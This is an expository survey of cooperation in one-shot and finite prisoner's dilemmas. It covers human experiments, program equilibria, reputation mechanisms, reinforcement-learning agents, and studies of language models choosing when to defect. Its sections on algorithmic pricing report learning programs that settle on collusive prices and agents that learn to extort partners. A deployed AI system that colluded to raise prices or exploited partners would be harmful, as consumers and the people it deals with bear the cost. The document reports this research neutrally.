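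The cooperation rate depends on the payoffs, so neither set of results gives one typical rate. For the standard example, the equation fitted to all 73 games predicts that 31 percent of people would cooperate, and the equation fitted to the 36 predicts 26 percent. These estimates are rough because the equations leave most of the variation between experiments unexplained.

Experience seems to lower the rate of cooperation. Dal Bó's subjects, who played many single-round games and saw each result, cooperated only about a tenth of the time.

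In 1996, Russell Cooper and colleagues compared single rounds with ten-round matches. Some subjects cooperated in single rounds, which the reputation model can't explain because a reputation is useful only if there are later rounds. Subjects cooperated more in the ten-round matches, which a fixed level of altruism can't explain. Most cooperated in the first round of those matches, and about a quarter did in the last. Apparently, a minority will cooperate even without future rounds, while a larger group cooperates only when more rounds will follow.

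### Players who think alike

The second premise, that neither choice affects the other, is harder to interpret when the players resemble each other. Suppose Column is an exact copy of Row and faces the same situation. He will make the same choice she does, so they will get either 3 points each or 1 each. That seems to be a reason to cooperate, even though her choice doesn't affect his.

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take or leave a visible $1,000. She also gets $1 million if a predictor has concluded that she will leave the $1,000, but nothing she does now can change the prediction. In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner can take $1,000, and each gets $1 million if the other leaves his. The other prisoner takes the place of the predictor.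 One way to predict a person's choice is to watch what a replica of her does, and another person in the same position is a replica, though perhaps a poor one.

The puzzle can arise even with a poor replica. If the other prisoner makes the same choice with probability p, a person who leaves the $1,000 can expect p million dollars, and one who takes it can expect $1,000 plus (1 − p) million dollars. Leaving it has the higher expected value if p is above 0.5005. The standard example requires much more similarity. A cooperator can expect 3p points and a defector p + 5(1 − p), so cooperating does at least as well only if p is at least 5/7, or about 71 percent.

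In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning "superrationality". He argued that if there is a right answer, equally rational players will all find it, so each should choose the answer that is best when everyone gives it. Anatol Rapoport had argued in the 1960s that two players who know each other to be rational should be able to cooperate, according to LaVictoire and colleagues (2014). Hofstadter tried the idea on 20 friends, asking each to make a single choice that would apply against all 19 others at the standard payoffs. Six cooperated and 14 defected. The cooperators scored 15 points each and the defectors 43. If everyone had cooperated, each would have scored 57.

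Lewis thought that a prisoner should defect, however alike the two prisoners are. She does better by defecting whether or not the other prisoner cooperates. If they are alike, her cooperating is good evidence that he will cooperate too, but it doesn't cause him to.

Leslie (1991) rejected this conclusion. He imagined a universe with two matching halves, in which a person who throws a stone can be certain that his double is throwing one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the double's throw and considered it just as good as causing it for someone who wants to make sure it happens. On this view, Row can make sure that her copy cooperates by cooperating herself. A causal theorist would answer that Row should hold her copy's choice fixed and compare what would happen if she defected with what would happen if she cooperated. The two sides agree about the facts of the case but disagree about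 which comparison should guide a choice.

For ordinary strangers, the disagreement may make no difference. If Row knows only that 40 percent of people cooperate, she should think her partner 40 percent likely to cooperate whichever she chooses. To justify cooperating, she needs evidence that he is likely to choose as she does. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, cooperators expected more cooperation than defectors did. People may use their own choice as a guide to others', or they may first form a view of other people and then choose accordingly.

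### Programs that read each other

One player's move can depend on the other's if the players delegate their choices to computer programs that can read each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, uses the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a text that other programs can compare with their own. Each player submits a program like this one:

> If the partner's program is identical to this program, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

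Suppose Column submits it. Here is what happens for three programs that Row might submit:

| Row's program | Row's move | Column's move | Row's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |

Row gets 3 points if she submits the same program as Column. Any other program makes his program defect, so she gets at most 1. The same is true for Column, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium, and both players cooperate in a single round. This is consistent with the dominance argument. Its second premise is false here, because Row's program affects what Column's does.

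Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such programs. Players can use them to get any payoffs they could reach by choosing their moves independently, with or without randomising, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold that player to. For example, both players could submit identical programs that make Row cooperate and make Column cooperate with probability one half, but that defect if the texts differ. Row would average 1.5 points and Column 4. The endless game also allows agreements this unequal, but only if the players are patient. With programs, patience is unnecessary because they respond to a deviation before anyone has gained from it. Both players always defecting is also an equilibrium, as it is in the endless game.

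Requiring an exact copy makes cooperation fragile. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* points out, if two programmers implement the same idea in slightly different code, their programs defect on each other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to its partner's behavior instead of the way the partner's code is written. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates how the partner would act against it and does the same.

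When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, until one of the simulated programs happens to cooperate without running another simulation. Every program in the chain then copies that move, so both programs cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain is about 20 steps long on average. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always defects averages 1.2 points, while one that always cooperates gets 3. Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, with each level of simulation taking the place of an earlier round.

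Both methods require the players to see the programs that will make the choices. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) notes that such complete openness is often unrealistic, and examines whether agents can cooperate when they know only how similar they are to each other.

### When nobody can be sure that a meeting is the only one

The third premise, that nothing follows later, is a prediction that may be wrong. Suppose Row's partner uses grim trigger, and she thinks there is a small chance they will meet another 100 times. By cooperating she gives up 2 points now, but if they meet again, she gains 2 points in each later round. So cooperating is worthwhile if that chance is at least one in a hundred.

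Delton and colleagues propose that human generosity towards strangers evolved because people sometimes misjudge whether they will meet again. Someone who mistakes a single meeting for the start of a relationship gives one act of help for nothing, whereas someone who mistakes the start of a relationship for a single meeting can lose years of mutual help. Since nobody can always avoid both mistakes, natural selection should favour people who make the first more often than the second.

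Researchers tested this in simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Helping reduced the helper's payoff by 1 unit and raised the partner's by 3. Half the pairs met once and the other half met repeatedly. Before choosing, each agent received an imperfect clue about whether its pair would meet again and judged which was more likely. It then either played tit-for-tat or always defected. At first, agents always defected if they thought they would probably meet only once, but their chance of cooperating in that case could evolve.

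| Chance that a meeting judged single was really repeated | Average length of repeated meetings | Cooperation in meetings judged single |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

A rough calculation for the first row shows why cooperation spreads. Suppose everyone defects after judging a meeting to be single, except for one agent, who cooperates. Her judgment is right 84 percent of the time, and each time she loses 1 unit, so her average loss is 0.84. In the other 16 percent, her partner has usually recognised that the meeting is repeated and cooperates, so she earns 10 units over five rounds instead of the 3 she would get by defecting at the start. Allowing for partners who misjudge the meeting and defect, her average gain is about 0.91, slightly more than the loss. With ten rounds, the gain is about 2.2.

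In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but they could evolve to need more or less evidence before concluding that they would meet a partner only once. They came to need so much evidence that they cooperated in about 60 percent of one-time meetings and defected in only 1 percent of repeated ones.

Zimmermann and Efferson reply that the agents are too rigid. They can reciprocate only by tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round, and they can't change their behaviour when they learn more about how long a relationship will last. But a second round proves that the meeting wasn't single, so people could defect at first and start cooperating in round 2, losing only one round's benefits. Zimmermann and Efferson also say that cooperation in single encounters does not reliably evolve in Zefferman's 2013 paper, *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not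 Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, and that where it does evolve, it matches what an unbiased, rational agent would do. The calculation above supports this last point, since it uses only accurate probabilities and expected payoffs.

In reply to Zefferman, Delton and Krasnow (2014) argued that a person who helps a stranger at an airport loses little if the two never meet again, while one who refuses may lose a great deal if they do. This is a good reason to be generous when a first impression can't be repaired, but a weaker one when the stranger would give a second chance. The evolutionary argument also has trouble when people can choose how much to help. *Super-additive cooperation* reports that in this case neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably supports one-shot cooperation by itself.

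### New partners from the same population

Two people who meet only once may still go on to meet others, and how a player treats one partner can affect how later partners treat her. Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that this can sustain cooperation even if players don't recognise one another and see only what their own partners do.

Imagine a town of 100 traders who pair up at random in every round. They all cooperate until a partner defects on them, and from then on they defect on everybody. If Row defects once and keeps defecting, there will be two defectors in the next round, then about four, then about eight. After nine or ten rounds, almost the whole town is defecting and she has nobody left to exploit. The larger the town, the longer this takes and the more patient the traders must be for the threat to deter her. These are approximate thresholds for the standard example, where δ is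 the chance that trading continues for another round:

| Traders | Lowest δ that deters the first defection | Expected rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 19 |

Any two of the 100 traders meet once every 99 rounds on average. If they could recognise each other but punished only those who had cheated them personally, cooperation would require a δ of at least 0.99. Contagion can sustain cooperation at a much lower δ because the whole town carries out the punishment.

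The threat must also be credible. A trader whose partner has just defected may prefer to keep cooperating so as not to speed up the collapse, especially if she is patient. Kandori assumed that, for a town of a given size, a trader loses enough from being exploited that no one would risk it to slow the contagion. Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that this assumption is unnecessary. Traders who are only just patient enough not to start defecting will defect once they have seen someone else do it, because they then have less future cooperation to lose. For more patient traders, Ellison used a public random signal that occasionally ends the punishment, which makes the threat milder and also lets the town recover from a mistake.

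However patient the traders are, contagion fails if the town is large enough. It also punishes people who have done nothing wrong. Shared records avoid both problems by letting traders defect only on those who have cheated someone. Suppose each new partner knows a trader's record with probability q and defects on her if she has ever cheated. A trader who always defects gets 5 points from partners who don't know her record and 1 from those who do. Cooperating is at least as good for her if

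δq ≥ g/(1 + g),

which is 0.5 in the standard example. This is the grim-trigger threshold with δ replaced by δq, and the number of traders doesn't appear in it. If everyone knows the records, δ = 0.5 is enough, as it is for two players who always meet each other. If only 60 percent of partners know them, δ must be at least 0.83, and if fewer than half do, no amount of patience is enough.

In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a simple kind of record they called image scoring. Individuals meet in pairs, and one can give up some payoff so that the other gains a larger amount. Helping raises the helper's score by one point, refusing lowers it by one, and individuals help only those whose score is high enough. Cooperation can evolve if the probability of knowing a partner's score is greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the recipient gains three times what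 the helper loses, that probability must be above one third.

Under a plain score, however, someone who refuses to help a cheat loses a point, just like someone who refuses to help a generous person, so punishing a cheat can harm the punisher. More elaborate rules excuse a refusal if the other person deserved it, but they require people to agree on who deserved what. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) explain in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* that earlier work suggests such rules are effective only when the relevant information is reliable and public. If two observers each misjudge one act in ten, independently, they will disagree about 18 percent of what they see. One may then see a refusal as fair punishment while the other counts it as a new offence, and such disagreements can spread until cooperation breaks down.

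Two people who meet only once can each still be playing one round in a long series of meetings with others. If restaurants everywhere could see how much a diner usually tips, she would have much the same reason to tip in a town she will never revisit as a regular customer has.

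## Learning agents trained on long but finite episodes

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward after each action, and adjusting it to repeat actions that brought high rewards. No computer can play an endless game, so researchers train agents on episodes of limited length and reset the game after each one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an episode is a match. Whether an agent learns to defect at the end of a match depends partly on how the programmer handles the last round.

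### A true end or a cut-off

An agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards from now on, discounted by the factor δ at each step. To do so, many agents keep a value estimate for each situation, or state, which predicts the return from there. After each step, the agent moves its estimate towards a target:

target = reward + δ × (estimated value of the next state)

The programmer can treat the last step of an episode as a true end, so that the learning target is the reward alone, or as a cut-off, so that the target also includes the estimated value of continuing, even though training never goes past that step. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) recommends the cut-off if the time limit is only a convenience for training. If the limit is part of the task, the paper recommends a true end and an agent that can see how much time remains.

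One of their examples is a simple version of endgame defection. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives it a penalty of 1 at every later step. An agent that can see the time learns to wait and jump at the last step, while one that can't does best never to jump. In another task, a simulated one-legged robot that could see the time learned to hop, then dive forward just before its 300 steps ran out, when falling no longer mattered. Robots trained with cut-offs, on episodes of only 200 steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps.

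### The last round of the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose an episode lasts 100 rounds, δ is 0.9, and the partner uses grim trigger. The agent remembers only the previous round's moves. Payoffs are the rescaled ones of the standard example. After 99 rounds of mutual cooperation, a well-trained agent would value its two moves like this:

| Last round treated as | Round number | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
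| True end | Visible | 1 | 2 |
| True end | Hidden | 9.2 | 2 |
| Cut-off | Hidden | 10 | 2 |
| Cut-off | Visible | 1 + 0.9x | 2 + 0.9y |

If the episode truly ends after round 100 and the agent can see the round number, it defects in that round. If its partner is also learning, cooperation can then unravel as in backward induction, but only gradually, because there is no reason for the estimates for round 99 to change until behaviour in round 100 has changed.

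If the round number is hidden, the agent has a single estimate for all 99 rounds that follow mutual cooperation. All but the last of these lead to another round, so the agent learns as though the match had a random ending, with a 98/99 chance of continuing after each round. It can't defect in round 100 without also defecting in round 2. At this δ, even a four-round episode makes cooperating the better policy.

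A cut-off gives the agent a reason to cooperate in round 100 because its learning target includes the value of later cooperation, which it would lose by defecting. But this can fail if the agent can see the round number. It then has separate estimates of the value of round 101 after cooperating and after defecting, and it never plays that round to correct them. If both estimates stay at a starting value of 0, the cut-off has the same effect as a true end.

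Hiding the round number also fails if every episode has the same length and the agent can read the whole history and has enough memory to count the rounds. *AI4GCC -- Track 3* (2023), on the difficulties of training several agents together, suggests drawing episode lengths at random instead.

### Learners that treat their partner as fixed

Removing the last round doesn't guarantee cooperation. The simplest way to train two agents is to let each improve its own strategy as though the other's would stay the same. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, call such agents naive learners and tested them in an endless prisoner's dilemma with g = 1, ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.96. They calculated the players' discounted totals exactly, so the game had no last round. That δ was well above the level needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Yet over 50 training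 runs, naive learners averaged only 0.02 a round on the rescaled payoffs, almost the same as for mutual defection.

This happens partly because an untrained partner acts more or less at random and hardly responds to what the agent does. Against a partner who cooperates half the time whatever the agent does, defecting earns 1 a round on average and cooperating earns 0, so both agents learn to defect. After that, neither has a partner who would reward cooperation.

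Learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, makes each agent allow for the effect of its strategy on what the partner learns next. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two strategies, and V₁ and V₂ the players' expected totals. A naive learner makes the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁,

where ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which changing θ₁ raises V₁ fastest and α is the size of the step. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂), its total after the partner has taken a naive step of size η. To a first approximation, this gives

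θ₁ ← θ₁ + α∇₁V₁ + αη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The added term, which the naive update lacks, multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's strategy by how far the agent can steer the partner's learning towards that change. If the agent starts to cooperate more after the partner cooperates and less after the partner defects, the partner gains more from cooperating. The partner's next update then moves towards cooperation, which benefits the agent.

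Two LOLA agents averaged 0.94 a round, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. In a separate comparison of learning rules, Foerster and colleagues obtained these averages:

| Agent's learning rule | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| LOLA | 0.72 | 0.96 |

An agent therefore does better with LOLA whichever rule its partner uses. But the exact method requires access to the partner's strategy and assumes that the partner learns naively, which is false when both use LOLA. In a more complex game, players collect coloured coins, and taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player. Agents with access to each other's strategies took their own colour about 80 percent of the time. Agents that had to infer their partner's strategy from its behaviour did so about 60 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from taking coins indiscriminately.

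### Adapting to a partner within one episode

Later researchers tried to avoid assuming how the partner learns. Alexander Meulemans and colleagues (2025) attributed cooperation to mixing naive learners, which update often, with slower agents that observe those updates and learn to influence them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed this division of roles. Their agents are small recurrent networks that read the history of the current episode, so they can adapt to a partner during play, although training changes their weights only between episodes.

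Each episode was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma with g = 1 and ℓ = 1. An agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a simple player with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent wasn't told which kind of partner it had. The learners came to cooperate with each other under two training methods, each run from ten random starting points. They ended up defecting against each other if the researchers identified the partner at the start of the episode or left out the simple players.

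Weis and colleagues then studied the steps of this process separately. An agent trained only against the simple players learned to recognise each one during the episode and find a good reply. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, drawing it into cooperating while keeping the larger share of the payoff. With one training method, the extorter earned about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 from mutual cooperation. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating. This last step was less reliable than the others because, under one of the methods, some pairs later returned to defection.

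The 100 rounds are meant to stand in for an endless game, but they approximate its payoffs only roughly. At the δ of 0.99 used in one of the methods, the missing rounds would carry 37 percent of the total weight. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds enough for networks as small as theirs, which is a claim about how the networks behave rather than about payoffs. The networks receive the whole history as input and the length never changes, so a network that learned to count to 100 could gain by defecting in the last round. Cooperation here may depend on a limit like the one in machines with too few states to count the rounds, but nobody has calculated how large a network would have to be for cooperation to break down.

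### Pricing programs that learned to punish

Firms that set prices repeatedly face a similar dilemma, in which a high price corresponds to cooperating and undercutting a rival to defecting. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let programs play this game using Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for charging price a in state s. Here the state consists of recent prices. After each round, the program updates one entry:

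Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[profit + δ × (highest Q in the next state)]

Each update includes the value of continuing, so the programs never face a last round. They are also independent learners of the kind that defected in the LOLA experiments. Yet across experiments of 1,000 sessions each, they typically settled on prices well above the competitive level and somewhat below the monopoly level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Treating the partner as part of the environment therefore doesn't always lead to mutual defection.

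The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and critics questioned whether they had learned to collude or had failed to learn to compete. Calvano and colleagues had raised the same doubt about an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory, and so no way to punish, restricted output even more than programs with memory. Economists now call high prices "genuine" collusion if the threat of punishment sustains them, and "spurious" if the programs have not learned that a price cut would be profitable.

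Q-learning can overlook a profitable low price because it updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged. If a low price did badly in early trials, its estimate stays low until the program tries it again. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that John Asker and colleagues traced high prices to this feature in simulations of programs without memory, and that there is a formal proof that updating the estimates for every price at once prevents high prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that programs with limited experimentation can lock in high prices, an outcome it classifies as spurious. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that collusion disappears in some settings if the programs explore enough. It also finds little evidence that firms use Q-learning.

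In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), Calvano and colleagues reply that Asker's programs explored mechanically, whereas programs that explore at random do learn to punish. In their follow-up, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), they accept that programs sometimes reach high prices where real collusion is impossible, and examine how exploration separates these cases from genuine collusion. Their evidence for genuine collusion is that the programs retaliate after a forced price cut and that prices depend on the discount factor, as they should if the prospect of future losses keeps prices high.

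Changing partners is a harder test. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) recounts that when Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the programs' gain over competitive profits fell from 85 to about 20 percent of the largest possible gain, then partly recovered as they went on learning. Nicolas Eschenbaum and colleagues switched learning off before changing the partners, and on average the programs went back to competitive prices. The programs had therefore learned to deal with one particular partner, not to cooperate in general. Their original collusion could still have been genuine, since two programs could have a working system of punishments that a new partner hasn't learned. Collusion survived the change when each program's only input was its own last price. Such a program can't detect a rival's price cut, so deterrence is an unlikely explanation for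 that collusion.

Slow learning may come from Q-learning rather than from collusion itself. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that more advanced programs can learn much faster, in some runs, to use collusive strategies that are best replies to each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) offers another explanation for high prices that requires neither punishment nor poor learning. A firm that adopts an algorithm commits to responding in a certain way, and a rival can set its own prices to take advantage of that.

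### Pricing with a last round

In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024), pricing agents for two simulated airlines sold a fixed stock of seats over 20 rounds, after which unsold seats were worthless. Backward induction predicts competitive prices throughout. On a scale from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly, agents trained with PPO scored 0.43 and agents trained with DQN scored 0.23. The DQN agents raised their prices during the episode and undercut each other near the end, but the undercutting did not spread back to the first round. The PPO agents finished at a collusive level.

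Hiding the round number lowered the scores to 0.36 and 0.19, although in the prisoner's dilemma it removes the reason for endgame defection. This test is weak because the agents could still see how many seats they had left, a number that falls as the deadline approaches. The episodes were also not separate encounters, because the same two agents trained together for 1,000 episodes under PPO and 50,000 under DQN. What one agent did in an episode could therefore change how the other behaved in later ones.

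Longer episodes led to more collusion under both methods. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the extra time for punishing price cuts. But when they forced a DQN agent to cut its price in round 1 or round 9, the agent broke even over the episode, so the punishment only just cancelled the gain from the cut.

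## How language models play when the end is known, hidden or random

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can play a repeated prisoner's dilemma without any training on the game. The researcher writes a prompt that explains the rules, lists the moves so far and asks for the next one. Because the model's information about the end of the match comes from this prompt, small differences in wording can change whether the end is known, hidden or random.

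### Ten rounds with a known end

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the sentence "You will play 10 rounds in total with the same player" and gave the current round number. The moves had neutral labels such as J and F, and the models saw the full history. Affonso took this format from a study by Akata and colleagues, who found that a capable model did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but badly in games that require coordination.

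Nine of the more capable models played only against scripted opponents, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always defecting, with one match per opponent in each game. The other 16 also played each other and copies of themselves. The table shows the percentage of matches in which a model cooperated in a given round. It combines all opponents and several games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

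| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 71 | 79 | 56 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 69 | 75 | 65 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 69 | 76 | 59 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 67 | 74 | 61 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 66 | 57 | 47 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 67 | 66 | 54 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 45 | 41 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | <1 |

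The three Claude models at the top cooperated in most last rounds, which few people do once they have experience with the game. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its matches in round 9 and in none of its 61 matches in round 10. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved nearly the same way, although Affonso treats a sudden last-round defection as typical of Google's Gemini 3 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated.

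Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have played something close to tit-for-tat through the last round. Its 57 percent cooperation rate in that round probably reflects the mix of opponents rather than indecision. Over the whole match, it cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner had cooperated and less than 5 percent of the time after its partner had defected. If it did the same in round 10, and 59 percent of its partners had cooperated in round 9, it would have cooperated in 57 percent of last rounds. That share of partners is plausible, because about eight of the 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma keep cooperating with a player who does the same. Affonso also reports that the leading Claude models cooperated 100 percent of the time in the standard game with an opponent who always cooperates, which must include the last round.

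Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour to the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which a self-interested player imitates a cooperative one until near the end. But in that model players choose at random in the closing rounds, so cooperation should decline over several rounds instead of stopping all at once. A simpler explanation is that Gemini 3 Pro took one step of backward induction, defecting in round 10. It would have had reason to take a second step and defect in round 9 only if it expected its partner to defect in round 10. The scripted opponents gave the models little reason to expect that, so these matches can't show how far back Gemini 3 Pro would reason against a partner like itself.

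### Disposition or oversight?

Affonso suggests that training has disposed the Claude models to cooperate for its own sake, and cites as evidence that they mention fairness and mutual benefit in their written explanations even in round 10. But Affonso concedes that they may just not apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate. The explanations don't distinguish between these two possibilities, because a model that had overlooked the importance of the last round might write the same things.

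Simple experiments could help show whether a model cooperates in round 10 because it is disposed to cooperate or because it has overlooked the end of the game. The most direct is to have the same model play a single round with a partner it will not meet again, so that it has no later rounds to consider. A model disposed to cooperate should do so about as often as it does in round 10 with a partner who has treated it well. If the model cooperated in round 10 only because it overlooked the end, it should defect more often in the single round. Researchers could also ask the model, before its last move, whether its partner will have a chance to respond. If it correctly answers no and then cooperates, it has not overlooked the end.

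Varying the temptation, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, would measure how strong such a disposition is. In the four versions of the prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, mutual cooperation always pays 3 points and the temptation is 4, 5, 6 or 7. A player who exploits a cooperator in the last round therefore gains between 1 and 4 points, while the partner always loses 3. Someone who values the partner's points *a* times as much as her own will cooperate if *a* is above 1/3 in the mildest version, 2/3 in the standard one, 1 in the next and 4/3 in the harshest. A model that cared moderately about its partner should stop cooperating at some point as the temptation rises. Affonso's last-round rates combine the four versions, so we can't tell from them whether any model did.

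GPT-5 Nano's behaviour is ambiguous too. Affonso describes it as treating each round as a separate decision to defect. But backward induction also leads to defection in all ten rounds when both players know the end, and GPT-5 Nano used the words "equilibrium" and "optimal" more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. A random ending would help distinguish these explanations, because a player who defects only because of backward induction has a reason to try cooperating when no round is known to be the last, while a player who ignores the future does not.

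### Known and random endings compared

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, made this comparison with six older models by repeating Dal Bó's experiment on students. In some matches, they told the models that play would last for one, two or four rounds. In others, they told them that after each round the match would continue with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same average lengths. Four copies of each model took part in each session and played against the other participants. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so g is about 1.17 and ℓ about 0.83. Here is the percentage of all moves that were cooperative:

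| Ending | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 1 round | 10 | 22 | 13 | 38 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Known, 2 rounds | 10 | 38 | 25 | 25 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Known, 4 rounds | 21 | 47 | 21 | 31 | 41 | 3 | 2 |
| Random, δ = 0 | 9 | 31 | 3 | 100 | 63 | 3 | 0 |
| Random, δ = 0.5 | 27 | 48 | 23 | 100 | 65 | 9 | 2 |
| Random, δ = 0.75 | 38 | 37 | 14 | 99 | 66 | 4 | 1 |

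Averaged over the six models, cooperation was higher under random endings, but the two Claude models account for nearly all of the difference. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models, like people, cooperate more when they may meet again. Without the Claude models, though, cooperation in matches of one, two and four rounds averaged about 9, 16 and 18 percent with a known end and 9, 20 and 14 percent with a random one, so neither kind of ending consistently produced more cooperation.

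The Claude models' cooperation did not depend on the chance of another round either. When that chance, δ, is 0, the match always stops after the first round, so it is the same game as a match known to last one round. People cooperated about equally often in both. Claude 3.5 cooperated 38 percent of the time when the prompt described a single round and every time when it described a zero chance of continuing. Raising δ from 0 to 0.75 made no difference, although cooperation is an equilibrium only if δ is at least 0.54. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning possible future rounds prompted the models to cooperate, whatever the probability.

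OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, defected almost always, even at δ = 0.75. Backward induction can't explain this, because the match had no known last round. Defecting is still a best reply for a player who expects its partner to defect. At these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile only if the player thinks the partner is at least 31 percent likely to use grim trigger.

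In a working draft from June, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested smaller models more systematically, using the Qwen 2.5 family in sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The game was a four-player public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. In each round, every player gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 and the group gains 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each gets 32 tokens, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 44. So g is (44 − 32)/(32 − 20) = 1, the same as in the standard example.

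In one version, Teo told the models that the group would stay together for all ten rounds. In another, the prompt set no fixed end and gave the game an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round. That chance is well above the 50 percent needed for grim trigger to sustain full contributions, although a match lasts only five rounds on average. The largest model with extra training to follow instructions contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more under the random ending. Smaller models with that training didn't respond to the ending, and neither did models of any size without it.

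None of the models reasoned back from the known end. Human contributions in the same game fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, but the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size. Teo then added the sentence "This is the final round." The largest model still contributed its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings, and Teo treats the exception as noise. Teo concludes that the model recognises the type of game and recalls a response that suits it, without working out what the current round implies.

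The final-round test may have confused the models, though. Teo's printed example describes a ten-round task but lists the results of only two rounds before announcing the final round, so a model could reasonably doubt one of these statements.

Teo also suggests that backward induction may appear only in larger models, since Affonso found last-round defection in some of the most capable ones. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 is also one of the most capable models and did not defect at the end. It may be able to reason backward but cooperate anyway.

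### Fifteen rounds with an undisclosed end

A result can mean something different if a paper misdescribes what the players knew. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected such an error in their own earlier paper. In February 2026 they had seven models play the standard prisoner's dilemma in pairs, exchanging messages before each move. The first version of the paper described matches of random length, between seven and 15 rounds, with an upper limit that the players knew. When the researchers checked their records, they found that every match had lasted exactly 15 rounds and that the prompts had given only the number of the current round, so the models had no information about when the match would end.

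Excluding blank answers, the models cooperated in 89 to 95 percent of moves, and the rate was still about 90 percent in rounds 11 to 15. The first version compared these rates with a prediction of constant defection, which follows in theory when both players know the limit. But the models didn't know that round 15 was the last, so conditional cooperation could be an equilibrium if they thought another round likely enough. For the same reason, their cooperation in round 15 isn't evidence of how they would play a round they knew was the last.

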